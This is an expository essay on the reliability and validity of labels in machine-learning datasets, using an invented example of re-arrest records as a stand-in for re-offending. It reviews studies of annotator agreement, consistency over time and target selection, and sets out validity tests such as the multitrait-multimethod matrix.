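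James recommends a confidence interval whatever the standard. For the clerks, the interval runs from roughly 0.93 to 0.97. It would be about three times as wide if they had double-checked only 200 files and split in the same proportions.

### One annotator, two weeks later

Annotators may not give the same answers when they label the same items again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had sixteen crowdworkers each label 50 items in four language tasks, such as spotting offensive posts and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The workers labelled the same items again two weeks later, when they were less likely to be answering from memory. They repeated their own earlier label 74.2% of the time, compared with 66.7% agreement between two different workers.

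Abercrombie and colleagues chose items because earlier annotators had disagreed on them, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary items. Even so, the gap between the two numbers is surprisingly small. If people change about a quarter of their own answers within two weeks, much of the disagreement between them could arise without any difference in their views. In an archive of more than 80,000 papers, Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 that checked whether annotators gave the same answers when asked again.

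They hoped the two figures together would show why annotators disagree. If people are consistent over time but disagree with one another, they probably hold different views. If their own answers change, the item may be ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators may be careless. This is plausible, but their own test did not support it. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, and the three groups did not differ significantly in either kind of agreement. The researchers also often disagreed on the sorting, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47.

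### A ceiling without a floor

Unreliable labels cannot follow anything else closely, and the attenuation formula of the psychologist Charles Spearman says how closely they can. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives it in this form:

observed correlation = correlation between true scores × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

The correlation between a label and an outside criterion, such as a survey of offending, cannot exceed the square root of the label's reliability. It reaches that maximum when the true scores correlate perfectly and the criterion contains no random error. For a label with a reliability of 0.81, the maximum correlation is √0.81 = 0.90. For a reliability of 0.49, it is 0.70.

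The formula sets no minimum for the correlation between a label and the criterion. A label's true scores include any stable bias, so they may be unrelated to the criterion, in which case the correlation is zero however reliable the label is.

The clerks' labels fall far below the ceiling. When two annotators answer yes equally often on a yes/no label, kappa equals the ordinary correlation between their labels, so we can take their kappa of 0.95 as the reliability. The ceiling is then √0.95, or about 0.97. But across the 2,000 people in the example, re-arrest correlates with re-offending at only 0.54, even with every clerical error corrected. If the police had arrested people at random, the correlation would have been close to zero, and the clerks could still have agreed just as well.

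The ceiling holds only if the errors in the label are independent of the errors in the criterion and of the true scores. *Statistical Assumptions of Substantive Analyses Across the General Linear Model* warns that when errors are correlated, unreliable data can make a relationship look stronger than it is. Suppose two measures each have a reliability of 0.81, their true scores are uncorrelated, and they share all of their random error. They will correlate at 0.19. If their true scores are identical as well, they will correlate at 1.00, well above the ceiling of 0.90. Criminal records could easily share errors in this way. If a parole officer copies a mistaken entry from the police file, the officer's notes will contain the same mistake, even though they look like a separate source.

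The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog describes a related calculation for comparing two pools of annotators, such as crowdworkers and experts. It divides the chance-corrected agreement between the pools by the product of the square roots of their reliabilities. If agreement between the pools is 0.60 and their reliabilities are 0.64 and 0.81, the result is 0.60 / (0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 0.83. The blog treats this as a measure of validity when one pool consists of experts, which is reasonable if the experts know something the crowdworkers don't. If clerks and lawyers read the same arrest files, though, the result could be close to 1 and still provide no information about undetected crime. The blog gives a better model from physics, where researchers can measure the speed of light from the motion of one of Jupiter's moons or with lasers, and there is little reason to expect the same error in both.

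### Disagreements that follow a pattern

The direction of disagreement can matter more than its amount. In the original example, each clerk marked "re-arrested" on ten of the 20 disputed files. Suppose instead that the first clerk makes no mistakes, while the second misses 20 re-arrests, all in group B. They still agree on 99% of the files, and kappa is still 0.95. But the second clerk's labels put group B's re-arrest rate at 5.5% instead of the correct 7.5%. Group A's rate stays at 15%, so the gap between the groups, which was already misleading as a measure of crime, grows from twofold to nearly threefold.

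Reidsma and Carletta ran simulations to see how such patterns affect machine learning. They generated 3,000 artificial examples, each with one feature and a correct label from a set of five. They then corrupted the labels to imitate human coders, in 200 versions that ranged from a kappa of 0 to a kappa of 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted examples and scored it on the other 1,000 twice, once against the corrupted labels, which are all a real project would have, and once against the correct ones.

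When the simulated coders made random mistakes, the network scored higher when tested against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones. It had largely ignored the mistakes because they had no pattern to learn, and some of its apparent errors were errors in the test labels. Labels with a low kappa could therefore be good enough for training.

The picture changed when the coders overused one label. Below a certain kappa, the network looked better than it was, because it had learned to overuse the same label and the test labels rewarded it for doing so. Where that point lay depended on how strongly the feature predicted the correct label:

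| Link between feature and correct label | Kappa below which the measured score was too high |
|---|---|
| Very strong | About 0.55 |
| Moderate or strong | Within the range usually considered tolerable |
| Weak | Could be above 0.8 |

Labels that pass the usual agreement threshold can still give an inflated test score, and the risk is greatest when the feature is least predictive of the true label. The simulation is simple, and real annotators make both random and patterned errors. Reidsma and Carletta report that changing the size of the dataset or replacing kappa with alpha made little difference.

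They suggest setting aside the items on which two coders agree and testing whether the coders' labels are related on the rest. A relation suggests a pattern in the disagreements, such as one coder regularly calling rhetorical questions yes/no questions. Finding no relation is weaker evidence that there is no pattern, since the sample may be too small or the pattern may not show up as a correlation. The test is also useless for yes/no labels, because every disputed item has one "yes" and one "no". For the clerks, it would be more informative to count how often each said "yes" on the disputed files, separately for each group.

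Artstein and Poesio accept the simulations but object to judging labels by how well a machine can learn from them. A model may learn a meaningless pattern well, and a reliability study is meant to support the claim that the labels capture something real. They consider agreement necessary for that claim but not sufficient, because two witnesses to an event can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Thomas and colleagues give an example from education. If the instructions define "student engagement" as raising a hand, annotators will agree very well but all miss the students who are quietly paying attention.

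### Separating the sources of disagreement

A single coefficient mixes together difficult items, annotators with different habits and momentary lapses. Chew and colleagues keep these apart by writing their three-way split of labelling error as a sum:

error = item difficulty + annotator's tendency + situational noise

Situational noise comes from things like fatigue or distraction. Each source of disagreement needs a different remedy. Clearer instructions might help with difficult items, while more training might help an annotator who is consistently too strict.

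Chew and colleagues estimated the three parts using the 500 sentence pairs mentioned earlier. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their answers in writing. Two months later, the same annotators judged all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were.

Chew and colleagues analysed these judgements under two definitions of error. The figures below are standard deviations on the log-odds scale, so a larger number means error rates vary more between items, annotators or rounds.

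| What counts as an error | Items | Annotators | Rounds of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label departs from the consensus | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| The annotator later rejects their own answer | 0.05 | 1.19 | Not estimated |

Researchers have to define the correct answer before they can use statistics to determine where annotation errors come from. If they define it as the consensus, most of the variation in errors comes from the items, but if they define it as each annotator's own considered view, almost all of it comes from the annotators.

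Under the consensus definition, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error. Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items partly from the pattern of the labels themselves, which makes this result less impressive. More interestingly, annotators were less likely to reject their own answers on ambiguous items than on others, as if they had a definite reading that differed from their colleagues'. Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's answers more often than their general strictness would predict.

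Chew and colleagues conclude that this task is better suited to individual interpretations than to a single shared truth. Four annotators are very few for estimating how much annotators in general differ. The researchers acknowledge that two people may consistently agree because they rely on the same bad shortcut.

### When disagreement is information

For some constructs, differences between annotators are part of what a researcher wants to know. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, criticise treating every minority label as noise. They note that people often confuse two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose answers are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but may be the only one who understands the item. Suppose ten people judge a comment, and only the three who belong to the group it mentions recognise it as an insult. A majority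 vote would record the comment as harmless and discard the answers of the three who understood it.

Background explains only part of such differences. Fleisig and colleagues cite studies in which people's gender and education did little to predict how they labeled hate speech, while their social media use and opinions about online toxicity helped a good deal. Labels also depend on the question asked. In one experiment they describe, people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. Similarly, an annotator may hesitate to say that a police report describes "a crime," even when the facts are clear.

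Researchers can respond by keeping the full spread of labels, so that the comment above is recorded as "30% offensive", or by modeling each annotator separately. Both approaches make it harder to remove bad work, since a careless answer can look the same as an unusual opinion. Fleisig and colleagues mention some partial solutions, such as including control items on which no reasonable person would disagree and checking how long annotators take.

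How much we can learn from a split vote among annotators depends on the construct. Whether a comment is offensive depends largely on how people react to it, so annotators' reactions are direct evidence. If six of ten people who read a case file believe the suspect committed a burglary, the split is evidence about the quality of the file, but their opinions don't change whether the suspect did it.

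## Why projects choose easy labels and stop at agreement

Computational linguists have warned since at least 2008 that annotators can agree and all be wrong. Many projects still check little besides agreement, and some do not check even that. Reviews of published work show how common this is, and interviews and one experiment help explain how teams choose their labels.

### What published projects check

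*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) gives the most detailed count of what papers report about quality control. It covers 591 papers that introduced text datasets. In 298 of them, people had labelled or written the data.

| What the paper reports | Share of the 298 papers |
|---|---|
| Some measure of agreement | 52% |
| A validation step, in which annotators or experts look over the labels | 41% |
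| An estimated error rate | 18% |
| Control questions with known answers | 9% |
| No agreement measure, error rate or control questions | 34% |

Klie and colleagues rated quality control as good or excellent in about 70% of these papers and "subpar" in the other 30%. One researcher did all the coding but went over every paper several times. The counts cover only what the papers report, and some teams probably did more than they reported. But the sample came from leading conferences and leaned towards popular datasets, so Klie and colleagues think the sample makes the field look better than it is.

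None of the checks in the table compares labels with outside evidence. In a validation step or an error estimate, someone rereads the same items and decides whether the labels look right, so the result depends heavily on who is reading. TACRED is a dataset of relations between people and organisations mentioned in text. TACRED's creators inspected 300 labels and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%, but another team later inspected the whole dataset and found 23.9%. The two teams probably applied different standards, or the first team overlooked mistakes that the second caught. Klie and colleagues treat the difference as a lesson about small samples, but a random sample of 300 has a margin of error of only about three percentage points here.

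An earlier review, *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020), found gaps in more basic information. It examined 164 papers, most from a preprint server, that classified Twitter posts. Five students read each paper independently, and at least two team members later rechecked it. Of the 74 papers with newly collected human labels, 24% did not say who the labellers were and 47% gave no information about their instructions. In 37 papers more than one person had labelled the same items, and 26 of those gave an agreement figure. Without the instructions, a reader cannot tell what the annotators were agreeing about. The papers are now old and all concern one platform, and Geiger and colleagues do not present them as representative.

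Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers in September 2022 and found 56 that checked annotators' consistency over time. Many of the papers searched involve no annotation, but even if only one in twenty had a use for such a check, the 56 would be just 1.4% of those 4,000 papers. More than half of the 56 are about machine translation. Not all of the 56 give enough detail to work out how long annotators waited before labeling the same items again, but most of those that do repeated the items within the same session, when annotators may have remembered their answers.

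*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation, selected from 30,897 published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. It argues that the field treats disagreement as noise and removes it by majority vote or statistical modelling. The review identifies themes in papers chosen for their relevance, so it cannot show what share of projects do this. It also covers mainstream machine learning thinly, because papers from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, were filtered more strictly than the rest and only 18 of 16,453 were kept. Its subject is consensus, which overlaps with validity but isn't the same thing.

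Teams also sometimes make checks that they don't publish. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications from 1972 to 2026 and, in late 2025, interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. Seven of the ten had calculated agreement. Eight had looked through a sample of labels to see whether they seemed right, but they hadn't documented or published what they saw. So teams stop at agreement less often than their papers suggest. However, all ten were researchers in North America and five worked on law, so they may not be typical.

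Harvey and colleagues sort annotation problems into five sources. The examples here are invented.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator doesn't follow the instructions | A tired clerk skips a page of an arrest file |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't settle the answer | Nobody told the clerks whether a court summons counts as an arrest |
| Impossibility | The item doesn't contain the answer | The page with the date of the arrest is missing |
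| Subjectivity | The answer depends on the annotator's values or beliefs | Clerks judge whether an offence was "serious" |
| Identity | The wrong kind of annotator gave the answer | A chatbot rates how safe a street feels, when the project wanted residents' views |

Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers treated all low agreement as annotator error and refused to pay many workers. If the instructions were ambiguous, refusing to pay was unfair to the workers and did nothing to fix the instructions.

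Annotators can get a high agreement score even when the records they label lack the information needed to measure what the project is studying. The two clerks agree on 99% of the arrest files because they are asked about arrests, but no one can tell from those files who re-offended.

None of these reviews counts how many projects compared their labels with outside evidence. Klie and colleagues list more than twenty recommended ways of managing quality, and that comparison isn't among them, which suggests that few people expect it.

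### How teams settle on a target

Many machine-learning projects start with a table of existing records and look for a column worth predicting, without ever hiring annotators. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants personable sales staff. "Personable" is hard to define and harder to measure, so the employer may settle for predicting sales figures, which are easier to monitor.

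Passi and Barocas spent six months observing a company's data science team and followed a project on car loans. According to the summary in *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), the team kept redefining its task as it learned what data existed and how predictable the alternatives were, and it replaced its first outcome variable when the data it needed was unavailable. Passi and Barocas conclude that teams fit their objectives to their data as well as the other way round. They observed this directly, but one team at one company cannot show how often it happens.

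Guerdan and colleagues looked for the same behaviour more widely. They interviewed 15 data scientists in late 2023, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had picked targets in past projects. They also gave each one a hypothetical task. The interviewees cared about validity, but they weighed it against four other things:

| Competing concern | What one interviewee did |
|---|---|
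| Simplicity | Dropped a more sophisticated essay-scoring model because the code was too fragile |
| Resources | Made do with the few student test scores available, rather than take up more class time with tests |
| Portability | Used coarse data on animals' health so that a model would work in different veterinary clinics |
| Predictive performance | Switched from heart disease to kidney disease as the measure of diabetic complications, because heart disease was hard to predict |

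In the last case, the input data also included biological markers closely related to the definition of kidney disease, so the model may have been partly predicting the outcome from components of its own definition. The researcher accepted this problem because the aim was to demonstrate a new method, but would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic.

Several of the people Guerdan and colleagues interviewed had fixed cut-offs for predictive performance, but their standards for validity depended on the stakes and on what they could work around. One used a minimum AUC of 0.7 to decide whether a project should go ahead. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person with the label than to a random person without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that interviewees were stricter about performance because a single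 number can summarize it but not validity. That is plausible, but it is their interpretation. They also recruited interviewees through their own professional networks, and people may remember their past decisions as more orderly than they were.

A preference for predictable targets can favour a biased label because of its bias. Return to the two invented groups of 1,000 people, and suppose a model knows only which group each person belongs to. The team can choose between re-arrest records and a perfect record of who re-offended. Group A has 150 of the 225 people with a re-arrest, and group B has 925 of the 1,775 without one. A model that ranks everyone in A above everyone in B therefore gets:

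chance of ranking a pair correctly = 150/225 × 925/1,775 ≈ 0.35

chance of a tie = (150/225 × 850/1,775) + (75/225 × 925/1,775) ≈ 0.49

AUC for re-arrest ≈ 0.35 + 0.49/2 ≈ 0.59

The same model has an AUC of 0.50 on the perfect record, because the groups re-offend at the same rate and so knowing someone's group doesn't help predict re-offending. A team that goes by AUC would choose the arrests over the perfect record, even though the arrests score higher only because policing is uneven. A real model would use more than group membership, but any input that carries information about policing can have the same effect.

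Experimental evidence suggests that people do favour targets that are easy to predict, even when they fit the goal poorly. In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) had 48 people choose a target in simulated projects, using software that let them try out candidates quickly. The software could recommend targets that fitted the stated goal, targets that a model predicted well, or a balance of the two. Faster trials helped people explore more efficiently, but also tended to lead them to targets that scored well and fitted the goal poorly. This happened even when people explored without recommendations. Showing them an estimate of each target's relevance reduced the effect. People in a simulation may choose differently from a team with a client to satisfy, but the evidence that high scores influence the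 choice is no longer only anecdotal.

### Testing the explanations

The usual explanation for relying on agreement is that it needs no answer key. Anyone can calculate it once several people have labelled the same items, whereas a team that already had the right answer for every item wouldn't need annotators. Harvey and colleagues give this as one of agreement's main attractions. Klie and colleagues go further and say that projects need to use measures of reliability, such as agreement, because nobody can measure validity directly. This doesn't follow, since a team can test a sample of its labels against outside evidence without having the right answer for every item.

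There is also direct evidence that money affects how teams check their labels. Klie and colleagues examined 288 agreement figures and found that 91 came from only part of a dataset. They report that some dataset creators had most items labelled just once to save resources. Seven of the ten people whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed said that limits such as time and cost kept them from using experts regularly. But none of these studies compares the price of an agreement check with the price of a check against outside evidence, so the claim that teams choose agreement because it costs less is partly conjecture.

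These two explanations are incomplete. Asking the same annotators to label some items again also needs no answer key, and it should cost roughly as much as paying a second person to label them. If convenience were the only reason for reporting agreement, projects would report annotators' consistency over time about as often, but such figures are extremely rare. When Harvey and colleagues asked about repeat labelling, one interviewee replied, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

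Habit and reviewers' expectations are the likely explanations for the rest. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees often felt that third parties would accept their labels only if agreement was high, even when they thought agreement was a poor guide to quality. One described a gap between what a peer reviewer will call good enough and what researchers "actually all should be doing." These interviews are direct evidence of what researchers believe about reviewers. Evidence of what reviewers expect would have to come from their reports or from conference guidelines, which these studies did not examine.

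Klie and colleagues' figures suggest that reviewers are not very strict about agreement, and that reporting it is more of a formality than a test that labels could fail. After excluding the 81 papers in which people only wrote text, where agreement hardly applies, 217 papers with labels remain. At most 156 of them reported agreement, so at least 61, or more than a quarter, got through peer review at a leading conference without it. Of the papers that did report agreement, 52% gave the number without interpretation or comment. Some that did comment described values below 0.3 as reasonable.

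Pressure to agree can also change what a project measures. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees worked on a team that was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Speakers in court interrupt one another constantly, so coders could not tell whether to count an exchange once or three times. The team decided to label longer stretches of text to raise agreement. As a result, a stereotype that came up several times in one exchange counted only once, although the interviewee thought repetition affects listeners. The decision may have been sensible, but it made the labels more reliable by leaving out relevant information.

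The availability of free records is the best-supported explanation for why projects choose the targets they do. Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees described working this way, and Passi and Barocas observed it. Klie and colleagues' sample shows how common this is. In 277 of the 591 papers, nearly half, the creators reported no human annotation and had collected labels from the web or generated them automatically. Another 16 teams had people check automatically generated labels, and ten of those teams reported error rates, which ranged from 1.4% to 16.6%. The error rate for the 277 is unknown, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be lower.

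Teams train models on a police department's arrest file because the records are free. That doesn't explain why nobody checks the file afterwards, since a team that paid nothing for its labels has more money left to check them.

The last common explanation is that leaderboards, public rankings of models by their scores on a shared dataset, reward accuracy on whatever label exists. This is reasonable, because a model that learns the flawed labels well moves up the table, while correcting the labels makes results no longer directly comparable with earlier entries. Geiger and colleagues say that many machine-learning conferences expect papers to use a standard public dataset, but they offer this as background and do not test it. Guo and colleagues' experiment shows that scores influence people's choice of target, but it didn't involve a public ranking. The effect of leaderboards on how people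 choose or check labels is still conjecture.

A less familiar obstacle, which may matter just as much, is that even a careful team may find nothing suitable to check its labels against. The team needs another measure of the same construct, and vague definitions make one hard to find. Harvey and colleagues cite a review of text collections labelled for negation, a fairly narrow grammatical subject. A third of the collections had no annotation guidelines, and the guidelines for the rest were incomplete or inconsistent with one another. Six of the ten interviewees had also struggled to reuse existing labels or guidelines, sometimes including their own.

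### What can be said for these habits

Agreement works well as a first filter. If two clerks reading the same file cannot agree on whether it records an arrest, there is little point in asking how well arrests measure crime. Measuring agreement takes relatively little work, and a team that finds a low score early can avoid collecting thousands of useless labels. Klie and colleagues sensibly recommend using agreement alongside other checks.

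The filter depends on annotators being somewhat free to disagree. Munir and colleagues describe workers who give the answer they think the client wants because they could lose their pay for an unusual one. They also report that many projects now ask people to check a model's suggested labels, and that people tend to accept a plausible suggestion when disagreeing takes more effort. Either practice can raise agreement without improving the labels.

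Improvising with existing data deserves a stronger defence than it usually gets. A developer of an online maths tutor wanted to know whether rewritten lessons helped weak readers, but had reading scores from only a few schools. The developer built a model that estimated reading ability from how students handled an early lesson. The model predicted the existing scores reasonably well, and the team used it to show that the rewritten lessons helped weak readers. Guerdan and colleagues argue that people who design every measure in advance would be unlikely to think of solutions like this.

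Another of their interviewees wanted to measure the work ethic of new college students. This data scientist predicted each student's school grades from standardised test scores, and counted grades below the prediction as a sign of poor work ethic. Teachers' grading habits, illness or a bad home life could produce the same gap. But while teaching a first-year class, the data scientist noticed that students who scored low on this measure were more willing to copy homework, and the scores also matched later dropout patterns. These observations are informal, and dropping out has many causes, but they come from outside the data used to build the measure.

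In each of these cases, somebody compared the improvised measure with something else. A developer of a veterinary model went through 20 or 30 rounds of revision with vets, who compared the model's disease definitions with clinical notes. In another project, a model accurately predicted the results of tests for coeliac disease. The team wanted to screen everyone who came to the clinic, but noticed that doctors had only tested patients who already looked ill. It found no way around this problem and abandoned the project, though the model's accuracy alone would have encouraged it to continue.

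Choosing a target because it is easier to predict is sometimes right. Guo and colleagues give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors would most like a warning 12 hours before it begins, but the early signs may be too faint to predict it reliably. A reliable warning three or six hours ahead could help patients more. This compromise is easy to defend because everyone can see that it gives up a few hours of warning. The loss is much harder to measure when a team uses arrests in place of crime.

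Held-out accuracy has the best record of all. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) criticizes how researchers treat disagreement, but it attributes much of the progress in language processing to training large models further on annotated datasets. Shared test sets gave researchers a common way to tell which methods worked. The resulting rankings can also hold on other datasets, as when popular image models ranked in the same order on ImageNet and on the deliberately different ImageNot. A test set with imperfect labels can evidently still help researchers find better methods.

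A better learning method reproduces its labels more closely, including any systematic error that its inputs can predict. This may not matter much when researchers are only comparing methods, because all the methods are tested on the same labels, but it matters a great deal once somebody uses the winning model's scores to make decisions about people. When training and test data contain the same mistakes, Passi and Barocas write, "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes." This is true for anyone who looks only at the test score. When the labels are arrests, though, information about offending that doesn't come from the police could still expose the mistakes.

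## Testing labels against outside evidence

A team can test a set of labels against each of the seven aspects of validity that Jacobs and Wallach describe. The order below starts with the test that takes the least work. The last column gives invented examples of how a re-arrest label could fail each test.

| Test | What the team needs | What failure might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility on inspection (face validity) | A sample of labels and someone who knows the field | Some re-arrests have dates before the person's release |
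| Coverage of the construct (content validity) | The written definition and an account of where the labels come from | The definition includes fraud, but fraud almost never leads to an arrest |
| Correlation with other measures of the construct (convergent validity) | A second measure for the same people | People who admit to new crimes are no more likely to have a re-arrest |
| Low correlation with what the label should not measure (discriminant validity) | Measures of those other things | Re-arrests rise and fall with patrols, whatever happens to crime |
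| Prediction of related outcomes (predictive validity) | An outcome that played no part in making the label | Areas with more re-arrests for violence have no more stab wounds |
| Support for known hypotheses (hypothesis validity) | A well-established finding about the construct | A scheme known to cut re-offending has no effect on re-arrests |
| Consequences of use (consequential validity) | Records of decisions and what followed | Judges detain more people from heavily patrolled areas, where re-offending is no more common |

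### Inspection and coverage

Inspecting labels can reveal some that are very unlikely to be right. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Tim Clifford, a respected New York City teacher with more than 26 years of experience. A value-added model, which estimates how effective teachers are from changes in their students' test scores, gave Clifford 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A teacher's effectiveness is unlikely to change that much in a year.

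Passing this test is weak evidence that a label is valid, because inspectors judge labels by what they already believe. Someone who assumes that group A is more dangerous than group B will find a false gap between the groups' re-arrest rates plausible. The same person might reject a correct label because it shows no gap.

To check coverage, a team compares the definition with how the labels are produced, looking for parts of the concept that the labels miss and for other factors that affect them. Income, for example, leaves out part of socioeconomic status, and health costs reflect access to care as well as health.

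A coverage check can reveal an omission without showing how much it matters. Suppose arrest records miss nearly all shoplifting. The omission changes few labels if most shoplifters are also arrested for other crimes, but many if shoplifting is usually their only crime.

### Correlations that should and should not be there

A convergent test can fail for a single person or for a whole family of measures. Jacobs and Wallach mention Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher who received a low value-added score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and parents. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) reports little or no evidence that some popular measures of bias correlate with other measures of bias. A low correlation means that at least one of the measures is flawed, but it doesn't show which.

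High correlations can be more dangerous, because two measures that share a flaw will appear to support each other. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS scores would probably correlate with scores from other tools that use arrests in place of crimes. The two invented groups show how misleading this can be if we assume that the courts convict 80% of the people whom the police re-arrest, and nobody else.

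| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who re-offend | 300 | 300 |
| People with a re-arrest | 150 | 75 |
| People with a reconviction | 120 | 60 |

Re-arrest correlates with actual re-offending at only 0.54, and reconviction at only 0.48. Yet the two measures correlate with each other at 0.88 across all 2,000 people, which most researchers would take as strong support for their validity. Both also put group A's rate at twice group B's. The courts deal only with people the police have arrested, so court records contain the same gap between the groups.

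A discriminant test checks whether measures of supposedly different traits correlate too highly. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes a test of "social intelligence" that failed this check. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with a subtest of general mental alertness that used a similar kind of task, such as memory or vocabulary. The results gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

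A valid measure of one trait should correlate with another trait if the two are related. Race and socioeconomic status are related in the United States, so Jacobs and Wallach would distrust a measure of status that had no correlation with race. Police may send more patrols to places with more crime, and then even a perfect measure of crime would correlate with patrols. A team should therefore write down the correlation it expects before it calculates the actual one. Campbell and Fiske add that a measure's low correlation with two other traits is no evidence about its correlation with a third that nobody measured.

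### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske's main proposal was to run the convergent and discriminant tests together. A researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and puts all the correlations in one table. Every score reflects both a trait and the method of measuring it, so two scores can correlate because they share a trait or because they share a method. To separate these explanations, the researcher needs at least two traits and two methods.

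In this invented example, the traits are violent offending and drug offending, and the methods are arrest records and self-report. The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities.

| | Arrests: violence | Arrests: drugs | Self-report: violence | Self-report: drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests: violence | (0.95) | | | |
| Arrests: drugs | 0.60 | (0.95) | | |
| Self-report: violence | 0.30 | 0.12 | (0.80) | |
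| Self-report: drugs | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | (0.80) |

Campbell and Fiske set four conditions:

1. Two methods of measuring the same trait should give results that correlate clearly above zero. The values here are 0.30 for violence and 0.25 for drugs, which is a weak pass.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between measures that share neither trait nor method. They are, since the latter are 0.10 and 0.12.
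3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. They are not: those values are 0.60 for arrests and 0.35 for self-report.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses. This needs at least three traits, because two traits have only one correlation between them.

The third condition fails badly for arrests. An arrest for violence correlates much more strongly with an arrest for drugs (0.60) than with self-reported violence (0.30). Random error does not explain the difference, since the two correlations are still 0.63 and 0.34 after correction with Spearman's formula.

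Most of the 0.60 correlation between arrests for violence and arrests for drug offenses seems to come from measuring both by arrests. If it arose because the same people commit both kinds of crime, arrests for violence should also correlate with self-reported drug offending, but that correlation is only 0.10. People who live where the police patrol heavily are more likely to be arrested for anything, and a search after a fight may turn up drugs, so that one person is arrested for both offenses on the same night.

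The matrix shows only that these arrest records are poor at telling violent offenders from drug offenders, and that a researcher who had looked only at arrests would have mistaken the 0.60 for a fact about crime. It doesn't show that the self-reports are right. If many people hide their violence from interviewers, that would also help keep the correlation at 0.30.

The methods also need to be truly different. Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of one scale, with reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. Agreement between two clerks who read the same arrest file is close to the reliability end. Agreement between police files and court files is a little closer to the validity end, and agreement between police files and a confidential survey is closer still.

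In many of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske found in earlier research, measurements correlated more strongly when they shared a method than when they shared a trait. In one study from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. *EviDial* (2026), a paper on assessing depression, reports a more favourable result. It treats nine symptoms as traits and five protocols as methods, and compares judgements of whether each symptom can be assessed. These judgements correlate at 0.74 on average for the same symptom under different protocols, and at 0.31 for different symptoms under the same protocol. Protocols that misjudge a symptom in the same way would also agree, and *EviDial* warns that these figures do not by themselves confirm validity.

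The correlation between two scoring methods can depend on whether it is calculated within posts or across them. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares two methods of scoring posts on a set of psychological traits. Within each post, the two methods' trait scores correlate at 0.71 on average, which looks like good convergence. Across posts, their scores for a single trait correlate at only 0.06 on average. Both results are possible if most posts have similar trait profiles, because each method can then get the typical profile right without detecting which posts differ from it.

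The paper attributes the low figure to differences in calibration, but a simple difference in level or scale doesn't lower a correlation. It also presents the equally low correlations between different traits as reassuring. But this result fails Campbell and Fiske's second condition, that two measures of the same trait should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits. For comparing people on a single trait, the relevant figure is the 0.06.

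*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) accepts the logic of the matrix but criticises how researchers usually apply it. Ordinary correlations mix real relationships with measurement error, and the original conditions had no significance tests. Marsh and colleagues measure each trait with several indicators, estimate the correlations with random error removed, and test each condition formally. This clearly improves on the usual practice, but it cannot remove an error that all the indicators share.

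They also argue that a "method" may be interesting in its own right. For example, a sheriff who forecasts jail bookings would want to know how policing affects arrests.

### Predictions, known findings and consequences

A predictive test measures how well the label itself predicts something else, which is different from held-out accuracy. The Word Embedding Association Test, one of the bias measures that van der Wal and colleagues discuss, appears to fail a test of this kind. Language software represents words as lists of numbers, and the measure uses these lists to check whether the words for a group lie closer to pleasant or to unpleasant words. Its results do not seem to predict how biased the software is when people use it for an actual task.

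The outcome used to test a label has to be independent of that label. Re-arrest will predict imprisonment very well, because people usually have to be arrested before a court can send them to prison, but this is no evidence that re-arrest measures crime.

Testing a known hypothesis can also show what a label leaves out. People of lower socioeconomic status tend to have worse health, and Jacobs and Wallach expect income, used as a measure of status, to mostly reproduce this finding. The exceptions would include students from wealthy families, who have low incomes but good health. Examining them could reveal that the measure does not account for wealth.

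However, a hypothesis can appear supported only because both measures use the same method. Suppose a theory links violence to drug offending. In the matrix, the two correlate at 0.60 when both are measured by arrests, but that support nearly disappears when one is measured by arrests and the other by self-report. Campbell and Fiske therefore want researchers to finish the convergent and discriminant tests before testing any theory. The "known" finding may also be doubtful if earlier researchers established it with the same kind of label.

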